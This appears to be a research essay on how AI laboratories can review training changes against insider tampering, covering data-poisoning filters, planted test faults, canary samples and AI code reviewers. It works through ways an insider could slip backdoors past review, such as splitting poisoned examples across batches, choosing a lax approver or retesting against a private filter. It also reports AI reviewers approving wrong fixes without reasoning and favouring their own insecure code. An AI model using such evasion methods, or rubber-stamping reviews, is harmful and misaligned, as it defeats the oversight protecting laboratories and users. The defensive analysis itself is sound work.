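Software has to check the 360 changes that nobody reads. It can confirm that a run reads the approved files, limit how often it repeats a batch, and apply Redwood Research's proposed test for leaks of reasoning, which needs no judgement about the content of the task.

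It's harder to verify that a change meant to speed up training does nothing else. Training with and without the change and comparing the weights isn't a reliable test, because training isn't deterministic and the weights can differ even if the change only speeds up training. Banerjee and Aarne want more research on training that auditors can reproduce exactly.

Filters for poisoned data are more useful in post-training than in pretraining. Banerjee and Aarne calculate that if 250 poisoned documents are enough to plant a backdoor, an attacker facing a filter that catches 99.9% of them would need to plant about 250,000. That would still be less than 0.0003% of the text in a very large model's pretraining collection. An insider who needs to get 100 poisoned examples past the same filter in post-training would have to submit 100,000, five times the size of the whole spreadsheet batch.

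The calculation assumes that the filter can recognise poisoned data. Banerjee and Aarne mention a technique, Phantom Transfer, whose poisoned data evades filters even when the defender knows exactly what the attack is meant to do. An insider who can run the filter privately could also keep rewriting poisoned examples until they pass.

The laboratory can find out what its software misses by having people review a random sample of these changes. At six reviews a day, they would read 1,500 of the 22,000 changes in the table's third row over a working year. If they found no faults, and would have recognised any they saw, the laboratory could be 95% confident that at most about 0.2% of the 22,000 changes, or 44 a year, were faulty.

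Anthropic has tried something similar. Its *Previous goals* (2026) describes a plan to check a representative sample of its post-training data and rewards for egregious conflicts with Claude's constitution, the document that describes how the model should behave. In October, Anthropic (2026) announced that it no longer does this routinely, because the process had found nothing that existing reviews weren't already catching. A more recent repeat of the check flagged nothing.

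This is some evidence that a random sample adds little when other reviews are working. But the process was meant to find conflicts that Claude could detect, so it might miss a broken test or well-disguised poison. Two months before the announcement, Anthropic had reported that its detection was missing some flawed environments. Random sampling can also be useful even if it never turns up a problem, because an insider can't be sure whether someone will open the file. In the table's third row, each change has about a 7% chance of selection, so an insider who submits five has a 30% chance that a person will review at least one.

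Anthropic may be replacing the sample with a broader check. By January 2027, it aims to keep central records of all its critical AI development and have AI search them for signs that people or models have manipulated training.

### Limits on workload and size

The evidence for limiting how many changes one person reviews is indirect. Anthropic's testers blocked fewer dangerous commands as their sessions went on. This supports having a limit but doesn't show what it should be, because a prompt takes seconds to review and a training change takes 15 minutes.

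With 40 reviews a day and five approvers, each person has eight, so a limit of ten would rarely matter. If two approvers were away, though, the other three could do only 30 reviews, and ten would have to wait. Without the limit, the three might try to do all 40 in the same six hours of combined time, at nine minutes each.

The evidence from code review on size limits is mixed. Reviewers commented less on each file in larger changes, but files in very small changes were more likely to need a later fix. A limit on changed lines also wouldn't stop the spreadsheet batch.

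A laboratory could limit the number of examples in a batch, but this works mainly by forcing people to read more. Suppose an engineer has to split 100,000 examples into 100 batches, and an approver samples 100 examples from each. If 100 of the 100,000 examples are poisoned, the approvers will almost certainly see at least one, because they will read 10,000 examples, which takes about 167 hours at a minute each. They would have about the same chance of seeing one if they sampled 10,000 examples from the undivided file.

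Limiting how many things one request can change may be more useful. An approver who receives a new dataset, reward and learning rate together can't tell from one trial run which of them caused a problem.

### Who chooses the approver

If authors choose their own approvers, an insider can pick the least careful one. Suppose four approvers each miss 20% of faults and a fifth misses 80%. Random assignment gives an average miss rate of 32%, but an insider who knows the approvers can choose the fifth and raise it to 80%. Reviewers can differ widely, as the Utah judges did.

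Random assignment also makes it harder to use an accomplice. If one of the five approvers is an accomplice, a tampered change has a one-in-five chance of reaching that person. But a resubmitted change has to keep its original approver. Otherwise an insider could withdraw and resubmit the request until it reached the accomplice, which would take five attempts on average.

Meta's experiment with team review requests suggests that assigning reviewers doesn't have to slow people down, though it didn't measure whether the assigned reviewers caught more defects. Two-person approval can satisfy SLSA's rule even if the change's author chooses the reviewer.

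The main drawback of choosing approvers at random is that they may lack the right expertise. In another of Meta's trials, authors often passed over the suggested reviewer for someone who knew the code better. A randomly chosen approver may not know, for example, that the reward must not depend on the model's written reasoning. A laboratory could choose at random from a group with the right skills, preferably outside the author's team. If the group is very small, though, an insider can easily guess who will get the request, and the original problem returns.

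### When time runs out

Some changes will still be waiting for review when a run is due to start. If the laboratory approves them automatically at the deadline, an insider can avoid review just by submitting a change when the queue is long. If 42 changes need review each working day and people can read 40, two will go through unread each day, or about 500 a year.

The alternative is to leave the change out until someone has read it. In August, Anthropic kept some high-risk RL environments out of training until people could review them. This shows that a lab can work this way for a while, but not whether doing so prevents more harm than it causes.

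Under a goal Anthropic has since retired, an official could, and usually would, let employees start using a new model before its alignment audit was complete, provided the audit followed within a reasonable time. A laboratory could treat urgent training changes the same way by saving a copy of the model, starting the run and requiring a review within a day. If the reviewer refuses the change, the laboratory returns to the saved copy and loses at most a day of computing. However, the reviewer would be under more pressure to approve, because refusing would throw away work that colleagues had already done.

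Someone also needs the authority to stop a launch. In OpenAI's sycophancy episode, that person could have acted on the testers' impression that something was off. To justify stopping any one of the training changes, a reviewer would have had to predict how the changes would combine. One case doesn't show how often such authority would help, or how often it would stop a good model.

The EU code suggests that at least one senior executive who isn't in charge of research or products should monitor how the company manages risk, though this role doesn't necessarily include the power to refuse a release. If a deliberate change seriously undermines the company's earlier case for a model's safety, the company must complete a full risk assessment before releasing the changed model. The code suggests allowing at least 20 working days for most evaluations, far longer than anyone could spend on each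 of 400 changes.

### Gaming the tiers

An insider who knows the tiers will try to get a harmful change into a lower one. If the person submitting a change chooses its tier, the insider can describe a new reward as routine maintenance. Software should therefore assign the tier based on what the change touches, and a person should be able to raise it but not lower it alone.

Honest people can also put a change in the wrong tier. Anthropic traced its leaks of reasoning to several misconfigurations in the software behind its environments. If a laboratory had reviewed that software once and then put every environment that used it in a low tier, each new environment would have looked familiar, and the leak could have spread to hundreds of them. Code that many environments share needs a more careful review than any single environment, along with automatic tests of what it does in practice.

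### Many small changes

Tiers are weakest against harm that comes from many small changes. In the example, laboratory staff make 88 familiar changes a day to models meant for release, or 1,760 over 20 working days. Each change may be harmless by itself, as those in OpenAI's update seemed to be.

An insider could also split an attack across batches on purpose. Suppose a backdoor needs 100 poisoned examples, and the insider puts ten in each of ten batches of 20,000. Each batch has a 7% chance of being selected for human review. If it is selected, an approver who opens 100 examples at random has a 5% chance of seeing a poisoned one. Across all ten batches, the chance that anyone sees one is about 3%.

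A laboratory can respond by assessing changes together. It might require a human review after the same person has made ten low-tier changes to one run, or compare the whole training mix with the last version that people reviewed. This helps with gradual drift, such as a growing share of answers that praise the user, but less with the divided attack, because 100 poisoned examples are only 0.05% of the combined 200,000.

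The finished model reflects the combined effect of all the changes, so it also needs tests. Banerjee and Aarne want laboratories to run automated tests on every saved version of a model during development, which would narrow down when a problem began. They think behavioural tests alone are unlikely to find a backdoor, and recommend also examining the model's internals.

### The price of waiting

If a large run has to stop for a review, the review takes up computing time as well as the approver's time. As a rough comparison, Anthropic discarded three days of training in February, which is as long as 288 reviews of 15 minutes each. Stopping a run of the same size for every review would therefore save computing time if more than one review in 288 prevented a loss like that.

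A second approval is harder to justify if the request sits in a queue. In the study of 400 code reviewers, the median wait for AI-written changes rose to 13.5 hours. If a run stopped that long for each review, about one review in five would have to prevent a three-day loss to justify the wait.

Most of the cost therefore comes from waiting for an approver, and a lab can reduce that wait without shortening the review. It could keep one approver on duty for changes to large ongoing runs and ask engineers to submit planned changes a day early. Some delays will remain, particularly when a run fails at night and the fix changes a reward. The lab can then restart from the last saved copy without that reward, or leave the chips idle until an approver has read the change.

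## How can a laboratory tell whether its approvers are looking?

When an approver accepts 200 training changes in a row, the approval log doesn't show whether they read the changes and found them all sound or accepted them without reading any.

### A check that found nothing

Anthropic had to interpret a lack of new findings when it stopped routinely checking a sample of its post-training data and rewards against Claude's constitution, because the check had added nothing to its existing reviews. It had once hoped to extend the check to internal-only models. When it retired the goal on 19 October 2026, it also wanted more time to think about which goals do the most for alignment.

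If the existing reviews are good, this is a reasonable decision, because people could spend the time on something more useful. But two checks can also agree because they miss the same things, which is more likely if similar AI models do the reading in both. Anthropic's reviews had certainly missed faults before, including the leaks of reasoning that Redwood Research criticised in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. (Those faults were in the software, though, and this check was looking for bad content.)

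A test with planted faults could have separated the two explanations. Suppose Anthropic had written 30 batches that conflict with the constitution, some blatantly and some subtly, and submitted them to both the existing reviews and the sample check. If the existing reviews had caught 29 and the sample check had added none, the case for dropping the sample check would have been strong. If both had caught the same ten, the sample check would again have added nothing new, but the result would have been worrying because both had missed the other 20. If the sample check had caught eight that the existing reviews missed, Anthropic should probably have kept it.

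The announcement doesn't mention a test like this, but Anthropic does plant faults to test some of its other checks. It has tested its alignment audits on deliberately misaligned models, though less extensively than it intended, and a key part of its RL monitoring caught about 90% of a set of known reward hacks.

### Planting a fault

To test human approvers in the same way, a laboratory first has to create faults to seed. The best source is its own past mistakes, such as an environment whose reward code receives the model's reasoning, or a test that a model can pass without doing the task. A second expert should then confirm that a careful person could find each fault in the time allowed, using only what the request page offers. Otherwise, an approver may miss a fault because the page lacks the information needed to find it.

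How common the fault should be within a batch depends on what the laboratory wants to measure. If 100 of the 20,000 spreadsheet examples contain a wrong formula, an approver who opens 100 at random has a 39% chance of seeing one, so a miss may be bad luck. With 1,000 wrong formulas the chance is over 99%, so a miss almost certainly means the approver opened too few examples or didn't recognise the fault. The rarer fault is a better test of whether the whole review could stop an insider.

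Next, an engineer who has agreed to help can submit the seed under their own name, at a random time, with the usual summary and chart. The software should assign it to an approver like any other request. Before submission, the laboratory should enter the seed's fingerprint in a sealed register that the engineer can't alter. Otherwise an insider whose poisoned batch is discovered could claim it was a test.

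When the approver decides, the laboratory records the decision, the reason, and which files the approver opened. A rejection counts as a catch only if the approver noticed the fault, since someone who sends the batch back over its file name would have approved it once it was renamed. The laboratory also needs to know how often each approver blocks sound changes, because an approver who rejects everything will block every planted fault.

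### Keeping seeds out of real runs

A test that plants a fault does more harm than good if the fault ends up in a model. Anthropic's experiment with permission prompts avoided this by changing only the text of the prompt, so approving it did nothing. Training data is harder to fake because the approver must be able to open the file and find something wrong in it.

The obvious safeguard is a list of files that training must never read. AI companies already use similar exclusions to keep test questions out of training data. Anthropic excludes some public tests by searching for canary strings, unique markers that the tests' creators put in the files. But according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Claude pointed out in a review of one of Anthropic's risk assessments that a data-exclusion mechanism had failed repeatedly and that some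 evaluations had leaked into training data. Anthropic called the criticism fair.

A laboratory therefore shouldn't rely on an exclusion list alone. It can keep seeded files in storage that approvers can read and the training system can't, so that a run started by mistake would fail for lack of data. The software should cancel the request as soon as the approver decides, whatever the decision. Every night it can compare the fingerprints of everything that runs have read with those in the register. The comparison has to cover individual examples as well as whole files, in case a colleague finds the seeded batch and copies part of it into another one. (A visible marker in each example would be simpler, but it would give the test away.)

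The equivalent for a seeded change to reward code is a request with an "approve" button that has no effect. If a laboratory can't isolate seeded requests in this way, it would be safer to test approvers on copies of old requests, outside the real queue, although they will know they are being tested.

### Thirty seeds

If an approver misses a share m of seeded faults, the chance of catching n in a row is (1 − m)^n. After a perfect score, the highest miss rate still consistent with the result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%. That rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n for all but the smallest tests.

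A laboratory needs about 30 seeded faults without a miss to show that the miss rate is below 10%, and about 300 to show that it is below 1%. Five catches in a row prove very little, since an approver who misses 30% of faults would catch five in a row 17% of the time. One miss in 30 raises the upper limit on the miss rate from about 10% to 15%, and three misses raise it to 24%.

In the example laboratory with 400 training changes a day, one seed per 100 changes gives four seeds a day. The team would receive 30 seeds in about eight working days, but each of its five approvers would take about 38 working days to receive that many.

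This takes longer if people review only the 40 most important changes each day. At one seed per 100 reviews, the team would see a seed every two and a half days and need 75 working days to reach 30. One seed per 20 reviews is more practical. It takes up two of the 40 daily reviews, or half an hour of the ten hours available, and gives a result for the team in 15 working days.

The result applies only to faults like the seeded ones, and the arithmetic assumes that the miss rate stays the same during the test. If approvers are less careful in the evening than in the morning, planting all 30 seeds in the morning will underestimate their overall miss rate.

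### Weapons that aren't in the bag

Airports have run this kind of test on a much larger scale. In threat image projection, a computer adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. Airports typically do this to 1% to 4% of bags. A security officer who suspects something presses a button, and the system immediately reveals whether the item was projected. If it was, the officer examines the image again without it; otherwise, someone inspects the bag.

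One purpose of planting threats is to make threats less rare, because people are more likely to miss things they seldom see. The clearest evidence that this works comes from a letter-search experiment. Becker and colleagues had students search 250 screens for a T that appeared on only 10% of them, and added 50 screens with planted Ts, followed by feedback. The students found more of the real Ts when the planted screens were mixed in, and false alarms remained rare.

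In another of their experiments, people searched for either a T or an O. When every planted target was a T, they found more of the real Ts but no more of the Os, and the reverse was true when every planted target was an O. In a version that used an eye tracker, where 80% of the planted targets were of one kind, people's overall detection rate rose from 68% to 76%. They looked first at things resembling the target they had seen planted most often, but didn't look at more of the screen, which may explain why they improved only on the kind of target that was planted. A laboratory that plants only broken tests may therefore get approvers who are better at finding broken tests and no better at finding poisoned data.

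A final experiment by Becker and colleagues suggests that people improve because they come to expect more targets, and that feedback isn't essential. Approvers might become more alert just from encountering more faults, though nobody has tested this on training changes.

Airport data suggest that projected images measure skill. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed nearly 1.2 million projected images seen by 728 officers at a European airport over four years. They compared the results with 1,184 covert tests, in which people recruited by the airport tried to carry real prohibited items through in their bags. Officers who scored one standard deviation higher on projected images had about 1.5 times the odds of finding the real item. An earlier study by other researchers found a moderate correlation in one set of data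 and none in another, so this larger study adds useful support.

Officers found 79% of the real items, a smaller share than they found of the projected ones, so an officer who scores 90% on the computer's tests probably finds fewer than 90% of real weapons. If a laboratory's seeded faults are easier to spot than real ones, it should expect the same bias and treat the miss rate for seeds as a minimum for real faults.

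Buser and colleagues compared officers with one another and didn't compare the airport with one that used no projected images, so their data can't show how many more weapons officers find because of the system.

### Tests that people recognise

A projected image can be recognizable as fake. For *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) asked 51 airport security officers to rate 600 of these images. About a third had a visible flaw or showed an implausible situation. In some, the weapon seemed to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe. Others showed a weapon where no attacker would hide it, such as a gun on top of a small purse.

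Most of the problems arose when the computer projected a weapon among loose items in a tray, where 65% of the images had a flaw or looked implausible, compared with 8% in bags. Riz à Porta and colleagues argue that the system still serves its purpose, since officers found two-thirds of the images realistic. They also warn that officers might start looking for signs of projection instead of weapons.

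Many similar signs can give away a seeded training change. The request may come from an engineer who rarely works on rewards, arrive without the usual discussion on the team's chat, or point to an unusual storage folder. The folder is hard to avoid because seeds must be stored separately to keep them away from the training system, but the request page can hide it by showing every file under the same kind of name. Approvers also talk to each other, so a seed sent to five of them will surprise only the first.

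Scores on the airport's projected images rose over the four years, perhaps partly because screeners had seen some of the images before. The airport replaced at least 10% of the images each year, but Buser and colleagues still couldn't separate the effect of familiarity from that of better skills. They recommend replacing the easiest images when average scores approach 90%. A laboratory could retire each seed after one use, but it would then need about 500 new ones a year to plant two a day. Reusing a type of fault in fresh data takes less work than inventing a new one, and reviewers are less likely to recognize it than a reused file.

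Buser and colleagues describe another risk. An officer who reports something suspicious and learns that it wasn't a test may wrongly conclude that the bag is safe. An approver could make the same mistake, or could assume that anything strange must be a test and so might reject a poisoned batch without telling anyone. The request page should therefore show after each rejection whether the change was a seed, and a rejected change that wasn't a seed but looks deliberate should go straight to someone who investigates tampering.

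Partly for these reasons, airports use covert tests as well as projected images. In a covert test, a real person carries a real item, and the test covers bag searches and pat-downs as well as the X-ray. A laboratory could similarly have a trusted engineer try, a few times a year, to get a harmful change to the point just before it would enter a real run, by any route, including those that skip the approver.

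### Canary samples

Data filters also need testing, and Banerjee and Aarne propose canary tests, in which the laboratory plants known malicious samples that a working filter should catch. If the samples get through, someone may have swapped the filter for a worse one or interfered with its development so that it never became reliable.

A canary sample tests a software filter the way a seeded fault tests a human approver. It is much easier to use, because people get tired, talk about the tests and resent them. A laboratory could send a thousand canaries through a filter every hour. A filter that is switched off produces no alarms, just like one with nothing to catch, but canaries would quickly reveal the difference, provided they took the same route as the real traffic. The headline about Anthropic's contractor chats describes filters on conversations rather than training filters, but the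 problem is the same.

Canaries work less well against an insider who knows what they look like, because a sabotaged filter can still catch a fixed set of canaries and let everything else through. The laboratory would have to change them often and keep them secret from the people who maintain the filter. Banerjee and Aarne also know of no technique that detects some subtler kinds of poisoning, such as traits passed on through unrelated data. Canaries of those kinds would get past even an intact filter, so they would reveal its limits but not whether anyone had tampered with it.

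### Cheaper signs of attention

Seeds take work to build, so a laboratory will be tempted to use figures that its software already collects. But an approver can score well on all of these figures without examining anything.

| Measure | How to satisfy it without scrutiny |
|---|---|
| Time on the page | Leave the page open during a phone call |
| Files opened | Open each file and close it again |
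| Rejection rate | Send back an occasional change over a trivial point |
| Written reasons | Copy yesterday's note, or ask an AI model to write one |
| Agreement with a blind second review | Approve everything, if the second reviewer does the same |

A laboratory can still use some of these figures to rule out scrutiny. An approver who never opened the spreadsheet can't have checked it, however long the page was on the screen. A written reason is more useful when the laboratory compares it with the log of what the approver opened. The central records planned in Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) might allow such comparisons if they include approvals.

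Rejection rates are the least useful of the five measures, and a target for them would push approvers to find fault with good changes. A sudden difference in rejection rates between two approvers who receive randomly assigned changes is more informative, because both should see about the same proportion of faulty changes.

In a blind second review, another person examines a random sample of changes from scratch, without knowing what the first approver decided. This covers faults that nobody thought to plant, but it is slow when faults are rare. If one change in 100 is faulty, the second reviewer has to examine about 3,000 changes to encounter 30 faulty ones, which takes 750 hours at 15 minutes each. Reviewing 30 seeded faults takes approvers seven and a half hours, and even if each seed takes three hours to build, the total is under 100 hours.

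A second review can also give a rough estimate of how many faults both people missed. Suppose the approver finds 20 faults in a set of changes and the second reviewer finds 15, including ten that the approver also found. The second reviewer found half of the approver's 20. If the second reviewer's 15 are also half of all the faults, the total is 30. Together the two found 25, so about five remain.

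This estimate is too low if both people overlook the same kinds of fault. In the extreme case, the second reviewer finds only faults already on the approver's list, and the estimated total equals the number the approver found. Anthropic's sample check had that result, which is why Anthropic needed a test with known answers.

### What to do with the scores

European Union rules require extra training for airport officers who score below a minimum on projected images, and some airports reward or penalise staff according to their scores. A laboratory should be slow to copy these practices, because its scores will be much less reliable.

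Reliability here means the share of the variation in people's scores that reflects real differences in skill rather than luck. Buser and colleagues cite recommendations of at least 0.7 for rough comparisons and at least 0.8 when the result affects someone's job. At the airport they studied, a reliability of 0.7 required about 100 projected images per officer while scores were below 90%. Averaged over all four years, 0.8 required 214 images. Scores later bunched near the top, which made officers harder to tell apart. In the last six months, reaching 0.9 would have taken 728 images per officer, more than any officer saw.

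An approver who meets two seeds a week would need about two years to reach 214. That exact number wouldn't apply here, since the number needed depends on how much approvers differ. If they vary as widely as the Utah judges who review search warrants, fewer seeds would be enough, but ten are certainly too few. Among approvers who all miss 20% of faults, about one in eight would miss four or more of ten seeds, and one in nine would miss none. A manager who ranked them by those scores would punish or praise them for differences due to chance.

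Punishing approvers for bad scores would also change how they review. An approver who fears a bad score can protect themselves by rejecting anything unusual, which delays colleagues, and the laboratory learns nothing from it. Approvers may also warn each other when a seed is circulating. An approver who realises a day later that they approved a faulty change has less reason to admit it, although the laboratory would badly want to know while it could still return to an earlier copy of the model.

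Pooled results are more reliable, and they can show what is wrong with the work. Suppose the team misses three of 30 seeds placed among the first four reviews of an approver's day, and 12 of 30 placed among the last four. That difference is unlikely to be due to chance, and the remedy is fewer reviews per day. If approvers miss half of the seeds in reward code but almost none in data, they may need training or a page that shows the scoring code's input. If they miss every seed submitted just before a launch, the problem is deadline pressure.

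Approvers should know in advance that the laboratory plants faults, roughly how often, and who will see the results. Airport officers know that the system monitors them and still miss projected images of weapons, so announcing the test doesn't spoil it. The announcement also avoids the resentment people feel when they discover that a colleague has been deceiving them. Insiders will hear about the planted faults too, which may help, because submitting a real fault is riskier when approvers regularly catch planted ones.

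Some results do call for a conversation with one person. If an approver accepts 15 seeds out of 15, each within seconds, that is more than bad luck. But the laboratory should first find out how many requests that person had that week and whether anyone had explained what to look for.

Good scores don't rule out collusion, because an approver can catch every seed and still approve the one change that a friend has asked them to let through.

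## Can AI reviewers take over the reading?

An AI model can read all 20,000 examples in the spreadsheet batch and in every other batch that arrives that day. Its performance also doesn't seem to decline as it reads more. In Anthropic's test with permission prompts, the AI classifier blocked 89% of dangerous commands however long the session lasted, compared with 13.6% for people.

Reading everything helps only if the reviewer recognises a fault when it sees one. In the Qwen experiments, the AI monitor read a sample of 100 conversations, of which about three were expected to be poisoned. It gave its top rating to one poisoned conversation and two harmless ones. At those rates, a monitor that read the whole spreadsheet batch would flag about 200 of the 625 poisoned examples and 400 harmless ones, which is more than enough to start an investigation. But if an insider hid 100 poisoned examples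 among 100,000 clean ones, the monitor would flag about 33 of them along with 2,000 harmless ones. These rates are very rough because they rest on three flags, but false alarms clearly matter as well as speed.

### Several reviewers for each change

The best-described automated review system is the one Anthropic uses for its own code. Clinton explains that when someone proposes a change, several AI agents review it, each with a narrow focus and access to information about past incidents. Ordinary scanning software also checks the change. An agent or a person then approves it, depending on the code's risk tier.

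A new AI reviewer starts in "shadow mode", where it only posts comments and people decide what to do with them until they trust it. The security team also tests reviewers by trying to get malicious changes past them. Clinton doesn't say how long shadow mode lasts, how many of the agents' logged approvals people later check, or how many bad approvals they have found.

A laboratory could review training changes in the same way. One agent might check whether reward code receives the model's reasoning, another might look for ways to earn the reward without doing the task, and a third might compare new data with the rules the model should follow.

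### Comments and faults

Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* announced a commercial version of the system. It reports that the share of the company's pull requests with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54%, and that engineers marked less than 1% of the system's findings as incorrect. In one case, the system flagged a one-line change that would have stopped a service from authenticating its users, and the engineer said they wouldn't have caught it alone.

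A review takes about 20 minutes and costs $15 to $25. At that price, a laboratory with 400 training changes a day would pay $6,000 to $10,000 daily, though a batch of ten million words would presumably cost more to review than a typical code change.

The rise to 54% doesn't show how many more faults Anthropic catches. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) cites a study at Microsoft in which only 15% of reviewers' comments pointed to possible defects. Anthropic doesn't define "substantive" or say how many comments led to a fix. Anthropic's share could have risen partly because the code got worse and gave reviewers more to comment on.

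The 1% figure measures how often the reviewer is wrong when it reports something. If a set of changes contains 100 bugs and the reviewer reports only 20 of them, engineers will have no reason to mark any finding as incorrect, but the other 80 bugs will get through. Engineers may also ignore a doubtful finding without marking it.

Another figure comes closer to a catch rate. Clinton writes that the automated checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, Anthropic's chat website. Those bugs got past the checks in place at the time, so catching a third of them would be a real improvement. But Clinton doesn't explain how Anthropic reached this figure. If someone judged each bug in hindsight, knowing where it was may have made it look easier to catch.

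All these figures come from a company that sells the product, and they concern code. Anthropic has published nothing comparable about AI review of training data.

### Bugs with known answers

Researchers can measure how many bugs a reviewer misses when they already know where the bugs are. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested AI reviewers on 1,000 past changes to open-source software, each with a bug that people later confirmed. Claude Opus 5, the best reviewer, found 71.9% of the bugs in its top five comments. Claude Opus 4.6, from about five months earlier, found 47.7%.

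Human reviewers had caught half of these bugs before the change went in and missed the other half. Opus 5 found 79.6% of the bugs that people had caught but only 64.2% of those they had missed, which suggests that people and AI find some of the same bugs hard. Even so, adding Opus 5 to the human review would have raised the share caught from 50% to 82%. (Bugs that nobody has ever found don't appear in the test.)

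AI reviewers did much worse on code from two large private codebases, partly because fewer of its bugs were visible in the changed lines. They also did worse on larger changes, and some trusted misleading descriptions of the change. These weaknesses all matter for the spreadsheet batch, which is a one-line settings change that depends on a very large file and comes with a description written by its author.

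*How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) reports a harder test, using AI-written fixes that had passed a benchmark's tests but were wrong by a stricter standard. Three Claude 5.5 models each reviewed 55 of these wrong fixes and 35 correct ones at three levels of effort. At every level, each model accepted at least 45% of the wrong fixes. Opus 5.5, the largest of the three, rejected only two of the correct ones.

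At its lowest effort setting, Opus 5.5 gave its verdict without reasoning in 18 of 90 reviews, and it approved the fix in all 18. Six of those fixes were wrong. This looks much like rubber-stamping, and a laboratory that lowers the setting to save money could get more of these approvals.

The 45% may overstate how badly the reviewers did. For 32 of the 55 wrong fixes, the original request may not have required what the stricter test checked, so some approvals may have been reasonable. But two of the three authors work for a company that makes an AI review tool, so they had little reason to make AI review look bad.

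### An outside test with attacks

Accidental bugs don't show how well a reviewer detects deliberate deception. Anthropic had Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, test the classifier that judges commands in Claude Code. Over two weeks, Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and shared a set of the successful ones with Anthropic. Anthropic then hardened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the environment it was protecting.

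Apollo tested the new version of the classifier on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks that the previous version had missed, and missed about 2% of those it had caught. This suggests that the improvement was general. Across these attacks and the ones Anthropic had seen, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

Anthropic warns that 7% isn't the miss rate for real use, because the attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted. The figure also doesn't cover an insider who can study the hardened classifier. If each attempt has an independent 7% chance of success, an insider who can keep trying unnoticed will need about 14 attempts on average to succeed. If the first blocked attempt starts an investigation, the laboratory has a 93% chance of catching the insider. A laboratory should investigate blocked changes and restrict who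 can run the reviewer privately.

### Shared blind spots

An AI reviewer adds little if it misses the same errors as the AI that wrote the code. InfoQ's *Anthropic Introduces Agent-Based Code Review for Claude Code* quoted a user who objected that Claude was both writing and reviewing the code. This arrangement is common. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) found 208,145 pull requests that the same AI product had written and reviewed, compared with 45,269 that a different product had reviewed.

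AI models tend to make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did accurate models, even from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as their abilities improve.

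More recent models have the same problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

That last number is more useful for reviewing changes than for answering exam questions. On an exam question, a majority outvotes the one model that is right, but a laboratory can stop a change whenever any reviewer objects and ask a person to look at the objection. This also produces more false alarms. If five reviewers each reject 6% of sound changes, the rate for Opus 5.5, and their errors are independent, together they will stop about 27% of sound changes.

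Clinton argues that reviewers with separate, narrow tasks don't share blind spots. Narrow tasks should help when a reviewer would otherwise miss a fault while concentrating on something else. But if all the reviewers run on Claude, and Claude doesn't understand why some reward is dangerous, giving them different tasks may not help. Running the same review again may not help either. When Shen and colleagues repeated 20 of Opus 5.5's reviews, the model gave the same verdict every time.

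A laboratory could use another company's model as the second reviewer. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested this on 30 pieces of code and writing by Claude, with 150 planted errors. Two separate reviews by Claude found 42.7% of the errors, while one by Claude and one by another company's model found 56.7%. However, two reviews by the other model did about as well as the mixed pair, so that model may have been a better reviewer. A cheaper outside model did no better than Claude. The study is small and has a single author, but it suggests that using a different model helps only if that model is also good at finding errors.

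An AI laboratory that uses a competitor's model might have to send confidential training data to that competitor. An openly available model can run on the laboratory's own computers but may be weaker.

It also helps to give the reviewer a standard that didn't come from the code's author. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that without a specification, an AI reviewer can only check code against itself. If the laboratory has written down, for example, that a model's reasoning must never reach the reward, the reviewer can check the code against that rule even if it has the same blind spots as the author.

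### Leniency towards its own work

A model might also judge its own work too leniently. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) found that models rated code as safer and more correct when they judged it in the conversation where they had written it. In one test, the chance that a model rated correct code above incorrect code fell from 99% to 89%. In another, models were five times as likely to approve code that they had made insecure by following hidden instructions.

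Moving the code to a new conversation largely avoided the problem. Simply telling the model that it had written the code made little difference.

Anthropic does both kinds of review. Claude checks its code for security problems in the same session in which it writes the code, and other agents later review the change in separate contexts. The first check may catch mistakes early and with little effort, but it shouldn't count as a second approval.

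Other studies found less favouritism. In *Style, Not Self* (2026), Claude Haiku preferred its own code to DeepSeek's 75% of the time, but two other models judging the same pairs also preferred Haiku's code, 63% and 64% of the time. Much of the remaining gap came from Haiku's preference for well-documented code, and no clear favouritism remained after the researchers standardised the code's style. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026) found little or no bias on tasks where software can verify the answer, but notes that the bias is clearest when models judge free-form text. The finding is therefore less reassuring for training data, because software can't verify things like the best way to answer a question about politics.

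### Too much trust and too little

Even with AI reviewers, people have to decide what to do with the warnings. Some will rely on the machine too much, a tendency called automation bias. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024), 29 developers reviewed small programs with planted problems. For some of the programs, they started with a review by ChatGPT. They kept 89% of its points and mostly looked at the lines it had mentioned.

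Developers typically found half of the planted problems, with or without the AI review. The AI reviews already contained 42% of the problems on average, so the developers who received them added very little, and they didn't save time either. Today's models would give them a much better list of problems, but a better list could make people less likely to look for anything else. A developer quoted in *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024) worried that reviewers would assume the bot had already mentioned any problems.

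Tufano and colleagues recommend showing people the AI review only after they have finished their own. This keeps the human check independent but doesn't reduce the reading, so a laboratory could have time to do this only for its highest-risk changes.

People also ignore correct comments from AI reviewers. *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (2025) found that developers acted on 60% of valid comments from people but on only 0.9% to 19.2% of valid comments from AI, depending on the tool. Those tools were much weaker than today's, and engineers mark only a small share of Anthropic's AI review findings as incorrect, which suggests that people now have better reason to take such comments seriously. But human reviewers at Anthropic have also dismissed correct warnings about RL environments.

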